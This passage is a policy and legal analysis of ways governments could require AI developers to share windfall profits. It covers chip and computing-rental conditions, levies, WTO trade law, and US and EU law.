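Singapore's government said it was consulting affected companies and did not condone firms using their ties to Singapore to get round other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). In Washington, the argument was mostly about who had written the rule. BIS (2026), the export office, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted, TechSpot reported.

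The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. Congress could also go further. The House has already passed the Remote Access Security Act, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). The Act would let the government control remote access directly rather than through controls on chips.

### From a test of nationality to a test of conduct

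The November rule depends on where a tenant's parent company is based, so a Chinese developer that offered half its future profits to a global fund would still need a licence that a French developer offering nothing would not. To turn the rule into an access condition, the government would have to let providers serve any large tenant whose parent company had accepted the sharing duty, and stop them from serving the rest.

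The exemption for American companies in the five countries offers a model, because it lasts only as long as the reports continue. A signatory could have a similar exemption that ended if it stopped opening its accounts. Providers already have to trace who owns their customers, so checking the parent company's name against a list of signatories would add little work.

As with the chip licences, only a law passed by Congress could extend the condition to American companies renting computers at home.

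A duty to share profits would also do little to reassure the United States about tenants it now bars. The United States restricts Chinese companies because it fears they might help China's armed forces. So the duty would probably be an extra condition for tenants it already accepts.

### What a rental clause might contain

No government has drafted a rental clause that imposes a duty to share. A workable one would probably have the provider, the tenant's ultimate parent company and the sharing fund as signatories. The parent's signature would bring the whole corporate group under the duty, and the fund's signature would let the fund sue in its own name.

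The clause should apply only to very large tenants. A threshold of 570 chips would include many universities, while a leading developer uses tens of thousands. The club might set the threshold at 10,000 chips and count all the chips a tenant's corporate group rents, from any provider.

The tenant could be required to pay the fund 1% on top of its rent from the first day, plus a share of any windfall at the Windfall Clause's rates. *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026) reports that the provider Nscale has a $45 billion contract to supply Anthropic from a site in West Virginia. The 1% payment on that contract would total $450 million over its life.

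That second promise has to remain in force after the rental ends. Otherwise a developer could train its best model on rented chips, move it to its own computers and end the contract before the profits arrived. The clause could cover any windfall within, say, 20 years of the last rental, but the provider could no longer enforce it by withdrawing service.

The fund would therefore need to obtain security while the developer still wanted the computing. A deposit of 5% of the Nscale contract would be $2.25 billion. The fund could keep it if the developer refused an audit or missed its yearly payments, which is probably enough to enforce those obligations. But the deposit would cover only about three days of the $250 billion annual duty in the earlier example. To secure the windfall itself, the fund would need the special shares discussed earlier, which pay out only above a high threshold, and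 the developer would have to issue them before the provider switched on any of the computing.

### Switching off a tenant that refuses to pay

Suppose the winner in that example refuses to pay. It rents all its computing from providers in the club and earns $2.4 trillion a year, in proportion to the computing it uses. If the providers cut it off completely, it loses about $200 billion a month, so after 38 days it has lost more than the $250 billion it was trying to keep. Refusing to sell it new chips would take more than a year to do as much damage.

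The winner's customers would lose their service on the first day, however, including hospitals in the club. Providers could soften this by taking away a tenth of the original computing each month:

| Month | Computing withdrawn | Profit lost that month | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | 20% | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| 3 | 30% | $60 billion | $120 billion |
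| 4 | 40% | $80 billion | $200 billion |
| 5 | 50% | $100 billion | $300 billion |

The total passes the duty in the fifth month, which still looks quick, but the developer decides which customers lose service. If the club accounts for 40% of the developer's computing as well as its sales, the developer could drop every customer in the club at once and still serve everyone else in full until the fifth month. The members would be back in the position of a country that has banned the product, and the developer would have months to find other providers.

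A better first step might be to stop the developer's training jobs but leave its finished models running. Hospitals that use those models would notice no change, while a developer with close rivals would start to fall behind. A developer far ahead of its rivals could hold out much longer, though, and it might disguise training as ordinary use. Heim and colleagues listed classifying jobs reliably when customers try to evade the check as an unsolved technical challenge.

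The provider may not want to enforce the clause either. Patience reported that Nscale lost about $1.7 billion on revenue of $307 million in the first nine months of 2026, and needs to raise more money to meet its obligations for 2027. A company in that position could hardly survive cutting off its largest customer. The law would have to compel the provider to act, and part of the tenant's deposit might have to cover the lost rent. The provider's lenders would also want to know how easily a fund could shut out the tenant whose rent was supposed to repay their loans.

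### Developers that own, split or move their computing

A sharing clause in rental contracts would not cover developers that use their own computing. Some leading developers run their own data centres, and Google is both a developer and one of the largest compute providers. Heim and colleagues wanted rules for providers to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, so that it could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. A government could extend a sharing duty in the same way, but Google would then have to enforce it by cutting off its own AI developers. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, which rents from both, so either would lose money as a shareholder by enforcing the clause against Anthropic.

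Many developers rent computing because building data centres is expensive. A strict sharing clause would give them another reason to build, and a developer close to a windfall could probably raise the money. The clause would then mostly bind younger companies, unless the club attached the same duty to chip sales.

A company could also stay under the threshold by splitting its order. The November rule adds up computing within one data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company could in principle rent 550 H200-class chips at each of 20 unconnected sites, 11,000 in total, without crossing the threshold. Training one large model across separate sites is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Serving customers, which would produce most of a windfall, is much easier to divide because a small group of chips can handle each request.

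A sharing clause should therefore count rentals across the whole corporate group. Every provider and reseller would have to report its large tenants to a common register, so that orders from companies with the same owner could be added together. Independent companies that secretly rented on another's behalf would still be hard to spot, although orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars tend to leave evidence.

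Providers outside the club are a bigger threat. If Germany and Japan required the clause and the United States did not, a developer could rent from Amazon or Microsoft instead, and German and Japanese providers would lose the business. Unlike other countries, the United States can get around this problem. Its November rule applies to American chips wherever they are, so it can cover a data centre in Portugal without Portugal's agreement. A club that controlled the chip supply could require every large provider in the world to use the sharing clause as a condition of buying chips, which is close to what Heim and colleagues suggested.

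American control is weaker at home. Nanos and colleagues noted that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, because the chips never leave the country.

### Access to finished models

The club could also withhold finished AI models, which most users reach through somebody else's computers. The United States showed in June 2026 that a government can do this quickly. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

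An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. None of these measures required a developer or a foreign country to share anything.

A club could use the same power to put pressure on states. Members might offer their best models only in countries that had accepted the sharing duty, and companies and hospitals in other countries would press their governments to join. This would work best on a country that has a promising developer of its own but still has a strong need for foreign models. It would put no pressure on the country with the best models, which is the most likely to owe money.

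Users can also prepare for a cut-off. Five months after Washington, in Patience's description, switched off Anthropic's top models for foreign users, Anthropic was testing a service that let customers run much of its agent software on their own machines. The model stayed with Anthropic, so customers could still lose access to it. Google offers Mistral and other non-Google models, which Patience described as a hedge against depending on an American company. Downloading a model's weights gives better protection, and the November rule removed the controls that the Diffusion Framework had planned for exports of some weights.

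The June episode supports the earlier worry that a sharing commitment could leave the countries it is meant to help relying on a service that Washington can cut off. Money would be safer once it had arrived, and so would model weights that the recipients could run on their own computers.

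## Would such conditions be lawful?

Nearly every country that might join a sharing club, or be pressured by one, belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members have promised not to discriminate against each other's trade. A levy on online AI has a fairly good chance of surviving a legal challenge if it treats all developers alike. Bans and chip licences are harder to defend, because trade law has exceptions for things like health, safety and war, but none for sharing money.

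### Equal treatment of goods

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods. Under article I, a member that gives an advantage to one country's products must give it, immediately and unconditionally, to similar products from every other member. If Germany admitted AI-designed robots from Canada but turned away similar robots from Brazil because only Canada had joined the club, Brazil would have a strong complaint.

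Belgium once charged a levy on foreign goods bought by public bodies, but exempted goods from countries whose family allowances resembled its own. Denmark and Norway complained, and in 1952 a panel decided that Belgium could not make the exemption depend on another country's welfare system. A club that favoured countries with the required AI sharing law would be doing much the same, and could face the same objection.

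Later panels have been more relaxed about conditions unrelated to where a product comes from. A club would therefore be legally safer asking developers to sign than asking their home states. If Germany admitted one American developer because it had signed and excluded another because it had not, the United States could hardly call that discrimination against American goods. But the club would put less pressure on governments.

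Article III forbids members from taxing or regulating imports more harshly than similar domestic products. The club's own developers would therefore have to accept the same sharing obligation as foreign developers, and they should do so anyway.

The levy has a worse problem when it covers goods. GATT members have long accepted that a country can apply a tax on products, such as value-added tax, to imports, but they have not accepted border charges that make up for a tax on the producer's income. Suppose the winning developer sells an imported medicine in France for €100 and the levy adds €5, while a French company selling an identical medicine owes nothing because it has never earned a windfall. France would be taxing an imported product more heavily than the same domestic one, which article III forbids even when the difference is small. France could reply that a French winner would pay too,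 but panels compare the products and give little weight to their makers' profits.

Trade law is therefore least likely to allow the only version of the levy that could cover a developer using its AI privately to design medicines.

### Online AI and rented computing

Customers mostly use AI over the internet, which probably makes it a service. But *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) points out that WTO members have never settled whether electronic transmissions are goods or services. If they are services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers them.

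GATS requires members to treat all foreign countries equally in nearly all services. But a member has to open its market, and treat foreign suppliers as well as its own, only in the services it has listed. The United States and the European Union listed computer services broadly in the 1990s. Many developing countries promised much less for services supplied from abroad, so Kenya may have more freedom than Germany to refuse a foreign developer.

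Trager and colleagues accepted that lawyers could debate whether these old promises cover AI, but assumed that they do, in line with earlier rulings on new technologies. One of those rulings counts against a ban. The United States had promised to open its market for "recreational services" and then stopped foreign companies from offering online gambling. After Antigua and Barbuda complained, the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, ruled in 2005 that the ban amounted to a quota of zero and so broke the promise. Germany could argue that it was only setting a condition for a licence, since any developer could enter by signing, but a developer that refused would still face a quota of zero.

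The levy would be easier to defend. Under GATS, a member may treat foreign suppliers differently from its own if the aim is to collect direct taxes (taxes on income or profit) fairly or effectively. There is a reasonable case that the levy is a direct tax, because it starts with worldwide profit and allocates it according to sales. The case is weaker for digital services taxes, which fall on revenue. The exception doesn't allow a member to favour one foreign country over another, so the levy would have to apply to every developer that hasn't signed, wherever it is based.

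Argentina once tried something closer to a club rule, putting tougher tax and financial requirements on services from countries that did not share tax information. Panama complained, and a panel found unequal treatment. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2016 because the panel had not properly established that the services were alike. It is therefore still unsettled whether a government's cooperation on tax can justify different treatment.

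Restricting rented computing raises fewer legal problems. GATS mainly protects companies that sell services into another member's market, and it has no general ban on members restricting their own exports of services. The United States could probably stop Amazon from renting computers to a foreign developer that had not signed the commitments without breaching many of its trade obligations. But if it enforced the rule by withholding chips from a data centre in Portugal, as it does for Chinese tenants, it would be restricting exports of goods. A foreign developer that already sold AI in the United States could also complain that it had lost access to a service its American rivals could still buy.

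### Chip exports

GATT Article XI forbids members to restrict exports through quotas, licences or other measures. A chip licence that depends on the buyer's promise to share is such a restriction. Article I's ban on favouring some countries over others also applies to exports, so it would cover a supplier that waived the licence for club members.

Keeping the condition informal would not help much legally. In the 1980s Japan's government monitored the prices of its chip exports and pressed companies to stop selling them too cheaply. In 1988 a GATT panel found that this was an export restriction, even though no Japanese law required companies to obey.

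Article XI exempts taxes and other charges. Taiwan could put a 1% charge on every AI chip it exported, or $300 on a $30,000 chip, and send the money to a sharing fund. If it charged the same rate to every destination, it would face little legal risk at the WTO. When they joined the WTO, a few members, including China, promised to limit their export taxes, but most did not.

China filed a complaint at the WTO against the American chip controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the controls concerned national security and that the WTO should not judge them.

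### Borrowing the defences for safety rules

A measure that breaks these rules may still be lawful if it fits an exception. In an appendix to their certification plan, Trager and colleagues argued that import and export bans on uncertified AI would probably fit several. Members may take measures necessary to protect life or health, so long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism. They may also protect their essential security interests. A separate agreement on technical barriers lets them set product requirements for legitimate purposes such as safety. These requirements should preferably be based on international standards, which the new AI organisation could supply.

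A panel deciding whether a ban was "necessary" would ask how important its goal was, how much it contributed to that goal and how severely it restricted trade. The panel would then ask whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues thought the danger from advanced AI would weigh heavily in favour of the bans, provided the bans worked.

This seems convincing for safety rules. An unsafe model can hurt people in the importing country, and refusing to import it removes at least some of the risk. But a model is no more dangerous when its developer keeps all the profits than when the developer shares them. The agreement on technical barriers is also of little use, since it covers products and how companies make them, while a duty to share concerns what a company does with its money afterwards.

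Climate clubs also have a legal exception that a sharing club would lack. In *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, Mavroidis and Tarr designed a club that would charge outsiders an extra tariff of up to 10% on nearly all goods, with higher charges on carbon-intensive ones. They defended it under the GATT article XX exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, citing a WTO panel that had accepted limits on greenhouse gases as conservation. They admitted that the club raised unsettled legal questions. AI profits are not a natural resource, so a sharing club would have to rely on another article XX exception, most likely the one for public morals.

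### Can sharing be a matter of public morals?

Governments have a lot of freedom to decide what their public considers immoral. In 2009 the EU banned most seal products because Europeans objected to the way hunters killed the animals, and Canada and Norway challenged the ban. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, although most of the killing took place outside Europe. It ruled against the EU on one point, because the ban's exception for indigenous hunters helped those in Greenland far more than those in Canada, so the EU rewrote the exception and kept the ban.

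Brazil also made a redistributive argument for its tax breaks to makers of digital television equipment, saying they would help poorer Brazilians get access to information. In 2017 a panel accepted that narrowing the digital divide and promoting social inclusion could count as public morals in Brazil. But Brazil lost because it could not show that favouring local manufacturers was necessary for those goals.

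So a club could probably persuade a panel that its public thought it wrong for one company to keep 2% of the world's income, but proving that a ban was necessary would be harder. The developer's home state could say that the members were free to pay into the fund from their own taxes, which would not restrict trade. The members could fairly answer that they objected morally to the developer keeping everything, and that paying in its place would not address that objection.

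The club's own levy would be harder to dismiss as an alternative to a ban, because it raises money without excluding anyone. Members could argue that it is not an adequate substitute, since in the earlier example a developer that signed would pay $251 billion and one that paid the levy would owe only $100 billion. But their case for a ban would be much stronger if they had tried the levy first.

The measure also has to be connected to the moral concern. The United States defended its 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods as a response to theft and unfair competition that offended American morals. A panel in 2020 was willing to consider this defence, but found that the United States had not explained how taxing the products it chose would help. Excluding a developer's AI until the developer shares its AI profits is clearly connected to the moral concern, while a tariff on everything from the developer's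 home country, of the sort Nordhaus modelled, would have almost no connection to it.

### May access depend on another government's policy?

In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. The Appellate Body ruled in *US–Shrimp* (1998) that a WTO member could, in principle, make market access depend on whether an exporting country had adopted a particular policy. This is probably the most helpful ruling for any club of countries that wants to make access depend on AI sharing commitments.

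The United States lost anyway because of how it applied the rule. It had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, negotiated seriously with only some countries, and given some countries longer to adjust than others. It then agreed to accept any comparably effective programme and offered to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the revised version, but the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001.

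A sharing club would likewise have to negotiate with everybody before imposing anything, and accept different routes to the same result. If the club required a windfall tax, for instance, it should also accept a state that gave shares in the developer to its public and sent the dividends abroad. Mavroidis and Tarr designed their climate club this way, letting members cut emissions by any method.

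Profits differ from turtles in how they are connected to the countries imposing the condition. The Appellate Body pointed out that the turtles, an endangered species, also swam in American waters. A club's strongest connection to a foreign developer's profit is that some of it comes from customers in member countries. That supports the levy, which takes only the club's share, better than it supports a condition on profits earned everywhere.

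### Does a duty to pay protect national security?

Governments like the security exception because it seems to let them judge for themselves. GATT article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, including trade that supplies armed forces and a "war or other emergency in international relations".

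In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel ruled for the first time on the limits of this freedom. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Central Asia. The panel held that it could judge for itself whether an emergency existed, and described an emergency as armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability in or around a state. It also required a government to name its security interests in good faith and to choose measures that could plausibly protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly deteriorated into an emergency of this kind.

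The United States failed this test in 2022. It had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that a global glut threatened the industries its armed forces relied on. Panels hearing complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye found that the glut was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed.

A worldwide surplus of steel is better documented than an AI windfall that nobody has yet earned. If AI put half of Germany's workers out of a job, Germany might persuade a panel that it faced an emergency, but it would also have to show that the emergency was in its relations with other countries. A club that acted before anyone had earned the windfall would find this very hard to show.

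Chip suppliers have a better security argument, since armed forces use advanced chips, but a sharing condition would weaken it. If the Netherlands says that selling a chipmaking machine to a Chinese company endangers its security, it can't easily explain why the danger disappears once the company promises money to a fund. It would be safer to apply security controls to some buyers and a separate sharing condition to the rest, and to defend that condition on other grounds.

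### Asking for permission

WTO members can also waive their own rules. They did so in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop rebel armies from financing themselves with diamonds, so that its participants could refuse to trade rough diamonds with non-participants. A waiver officially needs the support of three-quarters of the members but in practice needs them all to agree, so the United States or China could block one for an AI club. Amending the treaties is even slower. Mavroidis and Tarr noted that the two amendments passed so far took about 20 years each.

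A free-trade agreement between the members would not solve the problem, because GATT allows countries to use such agreements to remove barriers among themselves but not to raise new ones against outsiders.

If an outsider gave in, its consent would probably be valid. Under article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by the threat or use of unlawful force. Several developing countries wanted the 1969 conference to add economic pressure to the article, but the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not break the customary rule against interfering in another state's affairs.

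### The lapsed ban on customs duties

In 1998 WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing the promise until March 2026. At a conference in Cameroon, the United States then asked for an extension to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the US Trade Representative's office blamed those two countries for blocking a deal that 164 members had supported. Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but a meeting in October ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

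The promise had lapsed twice before, after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, and members revived it both times. This time two smaller groups have made their own versions. Jose described an agreement among 67 members, meant to be permanent, and a joint statement by 23. Both cover the content of a transmission as well as the signal that carries it, so they would presumably cover an AI model's answers. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reported that other members were still keeping the 67-member agreement out of the WTO's rulebook.

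The lapse matters less to a sharing club than it might seem, because the old promise was never enforceable through the WTO's dispute system and applied to customs duties rather than ordinary taxes. Jose noted that any charge on digital imports might in practice be a tax on consumption or revenue, because customs officers can't inspect a download. A club whose members belonged to either group could stay within the rules by billing domestic and foreign developers once a year instead of charging for each transmission.

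American trade deals may close the gap first. Indonesia is the only WTO member known to have created tariff categories for software and other digital goods, though it kept the rate at zero. It has agreed with the United States to remove them.

### Russia's case against the carbon charge

The best test of a border charge linked to foreign conduct is the ongoing WTO dispute DS639, which Russia began in May 2025 over the EU's carbon charge on imports. According to Interfax's *Russia request WTO panel to adjudicate carbon border adjustment mechanism dispute* (2026), Russia says the charge treats countries unequally, exceeds the EU's agreed tariff limits, disadvantages imports against European goods, restricts trade and lacks transparency.

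The EU refused to hold talks with Russia, which is waging war on Ukraine, and in July it objected to Russia's first request for a panel. A member can't block a second request on its own, and the WTO set up the panel on 25 September 2026. Thailand and 17 other members reserved the right to take part, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026). EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026) reported that the EU will join the proceedings but deal only with the panel, not with Russia.

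An AI club should watch how the panel treats the credit for carbon prices paid abroad. Because of this credit, identical steel from two countries can face different charges at the European border. If the panel accepts that the difference depends on what each producer has already paid, a club could use the same reasoning to credit developers for payments into a common fund. If the panel instead follows the Belgian case, the credit itself could be unlawful.

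Russia also calls the free allowances that the EU gives its own factories an illegal export subsidy, because a sector's exports help determine whether it qualifies, as Garg (2026) explained in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*. A club that softened the duty for its own developers to keep them competitive abroad would invite the same complaint.

The panel might never give a clear answer, though. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU said it had in effect suspended its WTO obligations to Russia for security reasons. If the EU relied on security as its defence, the panel could settle the dispute without deciding whether the carbon charge was lawful for other countries. But the EU has also said it wants an objective assessment, which suggests it would rather win by showing that the charge itself is lawful.

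### What a ruling is worth

Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals, because the United States blocks new appointments. In September 2025 the United States blocked a proposal made on behalf of 130 countries, the 90th time it had done so, according to Kanth (2025), in *WTO*. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it.

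The EU and the United States, the two governments that matter most here, have both avoided rulings this way. The EU appealed a ruling on its biodiesel duties in September 2025 (Bahamas Trade Info, *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel*, 2025), and the United States appealed one on its clean-energy tax credits in February 2026 (Bahamas Trade Info, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, 2026). For this reason, Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns* predicted that Russia's complaint about the EU's carbon border charge was unlikely to have practical consequences. The law firm thought the EU was more likely to soften the charge to please countries it was negotiating with, such as India.

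Some WTO rulings still have consequences. In December 2025 WTO members authorised the EU to take countermeasures against American goods in a dispute over olives, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* (2025). The EU, China and several dozen other members have agreed to use a substitute appeal process among themselves, so China could get a final ruling against a European levy. The United States has not joined, and it would probably respond to a levy with tariffs long before a WTO panel ruled.

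Even if the club lost a binding ruling, it would keep the money it had already collected, because WTO remedies normally apply only to the future. If it collected $100 billion a year for three years and then lost, it would have to change the levy or accept retaliation, but it would not have to return the $300 billion. When Antigua won its gambling case, the United States did not comply. An arbitrator allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year of its obligations on American intellectual property, which was too little to change American policy.

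The rules may also loosen. Trade β Blog reported that the United States wants to reform the principle of treating all trading partners equally. If it succeeded, a club could more easily discriminate against outsiders, including the United States.

### What American law allows

The US government needs authority from Congress to attach a sharing duty to chip licences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it restrict goods that could add significantly to another country's military strength and harm American security. The Act also allows export restrictions needed to "further significantly" American foreign policy or to fulfil declared international obligations. Sharing AI profits might qualify as foreign policy, and the legal case would be much stronger if the United States had first joined an agreement that required it.

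The president could not easily fall back on emergency powers to raise the money. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 ruling against the "reciprocal" tariffs, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that a 1977 law letting a president "regulate" imports in an emergency does not let the president tax them. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that the law also covers "regulating" exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

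That prohibition is in article I of the Constitution: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied it strictly. In 1998 it unanimously struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo. The Court rejected the government's argument that this was a fee for using ports, because the charge rose with the value of the goods and had little to do with what each ship cost the port.

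American law is therefore almost the reverse of WTO law. GATT lets a country tax its exports but not restrict them with licences, whereas the US Constitution allows export licences but forbids export taxes. A 1% charge on chip exports would be fairly safe in Taiwan but void in the United States.

### Were the chip payments legal?

The government's 15% cut of H20 sales looks legally doubtful. Under the 2018 Act, officials may charge no fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The government could answer that the money was a share of later sales and that the companies had agreed to it. But if a company can get a licence only by agreeing to pay, the payment is hard to distinguish from a fee.

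The export clause might not bar the government from demanding the money. Factories in Taiwan make the H20, and chips that go straight from there to China are arguably not exported "from any State". But the government would still need a law that allowed the demand, and *Learning Resources* makes judges less likely to infer one.

For the H200, officials chose a legally stronger form by making the 25% an import tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that section 232 permits charges on imports as well as quotas, and the 2026 ruling did not change that. A critic could still call the tariff a disguised export tax, since the chips enter the country on their way to China and the government exempts similar chips bound for American data centres. A court might agree, but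 officials can at least cite a statute for the payment.

A court may never rule on either question. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging officials in court. Nvidia has the clearest right to sue, but it may be reluctant to do so because it needs the same officials to approve its next licence.

A sharing promise would be easier to defend than either payment, because a Chinese or French buyer would owe the American government nothing and would pay an independent fund only if it earned a windfall. Opponents could still argue that a duty worth $250 billion a year was a tax Congress never approved.

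Congress could remove much of the doubt:

- It could add sharing to the purposes of the 2018 Act and say plainly that licences may require it.
- It could tax the profits of American developers and chipmakers, including profits from exports. The Supreme Court held in 1918 that a general income tax on an exporter is not a tax on exports.
- It could direct the money abroad, since only Congress can authorise spending tariff and tax revenue.
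- It could extend export controls to rented computing, as the bill that has already passed the House would do.

Congress could not allow a tax on exports without a constitutional amendment. A later Congress could also repeal even the best-drafted law, perhaps in the year the first large payment fell due.

### What European law allows

The EU decides trade policy mostly by qualified majority, a vote of at least 15 of its 27 countries representing at least 65% of its people. Tax laws need the agreement of all 27. So the EU could adopt an access condition over the objections of Ireland and Hungary, but either country could block a levy.

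This difference has affected earlier proposals. In 2018 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide 3% digital services tax, which Ireland, Denmark and Sweden blocked. Poland and then Hungary held up the 15% minimum tax for months before the EU agreed to it in December 2022. The carbon charge avoided this because the EU passed it by majority as an environmental law. A levy that took a share of AI profits would be much harder to present as anything other than a tax.

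The EU could impose an access condition under its trade powers or its power to harmonise its internal market, on which it based most of the AI Act. It would have to show that the condition's aim was to regulate trade or to prevent 27 conflicting sets of national rules. A developer would argue that the aim was to raise money, and if that argument succeeded, the EU would again need unanimity.

The access condition is therefore the EU's easiest option politically, since it needs only a majority vote. It is also the weakest under trade law because it may break the EU's promises on services. The levy would be easier to defend at the WTO but needs every government's vote.

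Willing countries can instead act alone, as France, Italy, Spain and Austria did with their digital services taxes. In 2020 the EU's court upheld a Hungarian tax on telephone companies' revenue, even though its higher rates fell mainly on foreign-owned firms. Nine or more countries can also pass a shared law that binds only them, under enhanced cooperation. In 2013 eleven got permission to do this for a tax on financial trades, but they never agreed on the details.

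The EU has less control over exports of chipmaking machinery. National governments issue the licences under a common EU regulation, so the Netherlands decides what ASML may ship. The regulation lets a country add its own controls for reasons such as public security and human rights. The Netherlands would struggle to justify a profit-sharing duty on either ground.

The EU also has a law against economic coercion, in force since December 2023, which lets it retaliate by qualified majority vote when a foreign government uses trade threats to force a policy change. The EU could use it against American tariffs aimed at a levy. But a sharing club would also be using trade threats to change other countries' policies, and those countries could pass similar laws.

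### How the levers compare

The ratings assume that the club applies the same duty to its own developers and negotiates with outsiders first.

| Lever | Main legal obstacle | Best defence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI from developers that have not signed | Promises to open services markets | Public morals, with the condition on developers and not on their home states | Weak to moderate |
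| Levy on online AI sales | Equal treatment of foreign suppliers; unanimity in the EU | Same rate for everyone, and the GATS exception for direct taxes | Fairly strong at the WTO |
| Levy on all goods the developer sells | GATT ban on taxing imports more than similar domestic goods | A domestic winner would pay the same | Weak |
| General tariff on an outsider's home country | Equal treatment and agreed tariff limits | Public morals, with little connection to the goods taxed | Very weak |
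| Chip licence that requires a sharing promise | GATT ban on export restrictions; limited purposes of American export law | An international agreement, and an act of Congress | Weak at the WTO, moderate in American law |
| Charge on chip exports | The US Constitution | GATT allows export taxes at an equal rate | Strong for Taiwan, none for the United States |
| Sharing clause in computing rentals | No law yet gives governments clear power to require it | GATS hardly restricts exports of services | Fairly strong once a legislature acts |

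## Would the pressure reach state programmes and rival blocs?

A lawful condition still fails if the outsider can do without what the club withholds. In most of the earlier examples, the outsider was a private company that needed foreign customers and American chips. But a government could build advanced AI itself, and China makes some of its own chips.

### Four kinds of outsider

This is a rough judgement of how much pressure each lever would put on four kinds of developer that have not accepted the sharing duty:

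| Developer | Sales in member markets | AI chips | Rented computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company in a small state, such as Switzerland | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Private company in a rival bloc, such as China | Moderate, if it sells abroad | Moderate, and probably weaker after 2030 | Moderate, through data centres outside the bloc |
| State programme in a rival bloc | Almost none | Moderate at best | Weak |
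| State programme inside the club, such as an American military laboratory | Almost none | Weak | Weak |

The Swiss company is the least able to refuse. Switzerland produces less than 1% of the world's output, so nearly all the company's possible customers are abroad, and it has to import its chips or rent them. It could try to buy from China instead. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Huawei admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand, as Peddie reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), so it is unlikely to supply many outsiders soon.

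A private Chinese developer has a large home market, but about five-sixths of the world economy is outside China. Closing member markets would therefore hurt a company that hoped to earn a windfall, though less so if it gave its models away. With some exceptions, China's leading labs publish the details of their models and sell access for far less than American companies do, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China.

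The company's own government might also forbid it to sign. Since 2021, China's commerce ministry has had the power to order companies not to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified. A company that had to choose would probably give up its German customers rather than defy the Chinese authorities.

A Chinese state programme might have no foreign customers, and its managers would be very unlikely to train a secret model in a rented data centre in Malaysia. So only a shortage of chips could put much pressure on it. Even that might work slowly, because a government can stockpile chips and doesn't need them to earn money.

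The American military laboratory poses a different problem, because its government may have joined the club and promised to share on its behalf. The laboratory needs no export licence to use chips at home, and it can rent computing power from American companies. If it shared nothing, the other members would have to penalise the United States as a whole.

### What would a government laboratory owe?

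The Windfall Clause bases payments on profit, which a government laboratory may not make. An army could use an AI system to plan its supplies and break foreign codes without selling anything. The clause's formula would then set the payment at zero, however valuable the system was.

Members could base the duty on national income instead. Suppose a country with a $30 trillion economy normally grows by 2% a year, then grows by 10% after its government puts a state-built AI into every ministry and factory. The extra output in the first year is $2.4 trillion, the same as the winner's profit in the earlier example, so at the same rates the country would owe about $250 billion. But economists would argue over how much of the growth came from AI, and the government that owed the money would also publish the growth figures.

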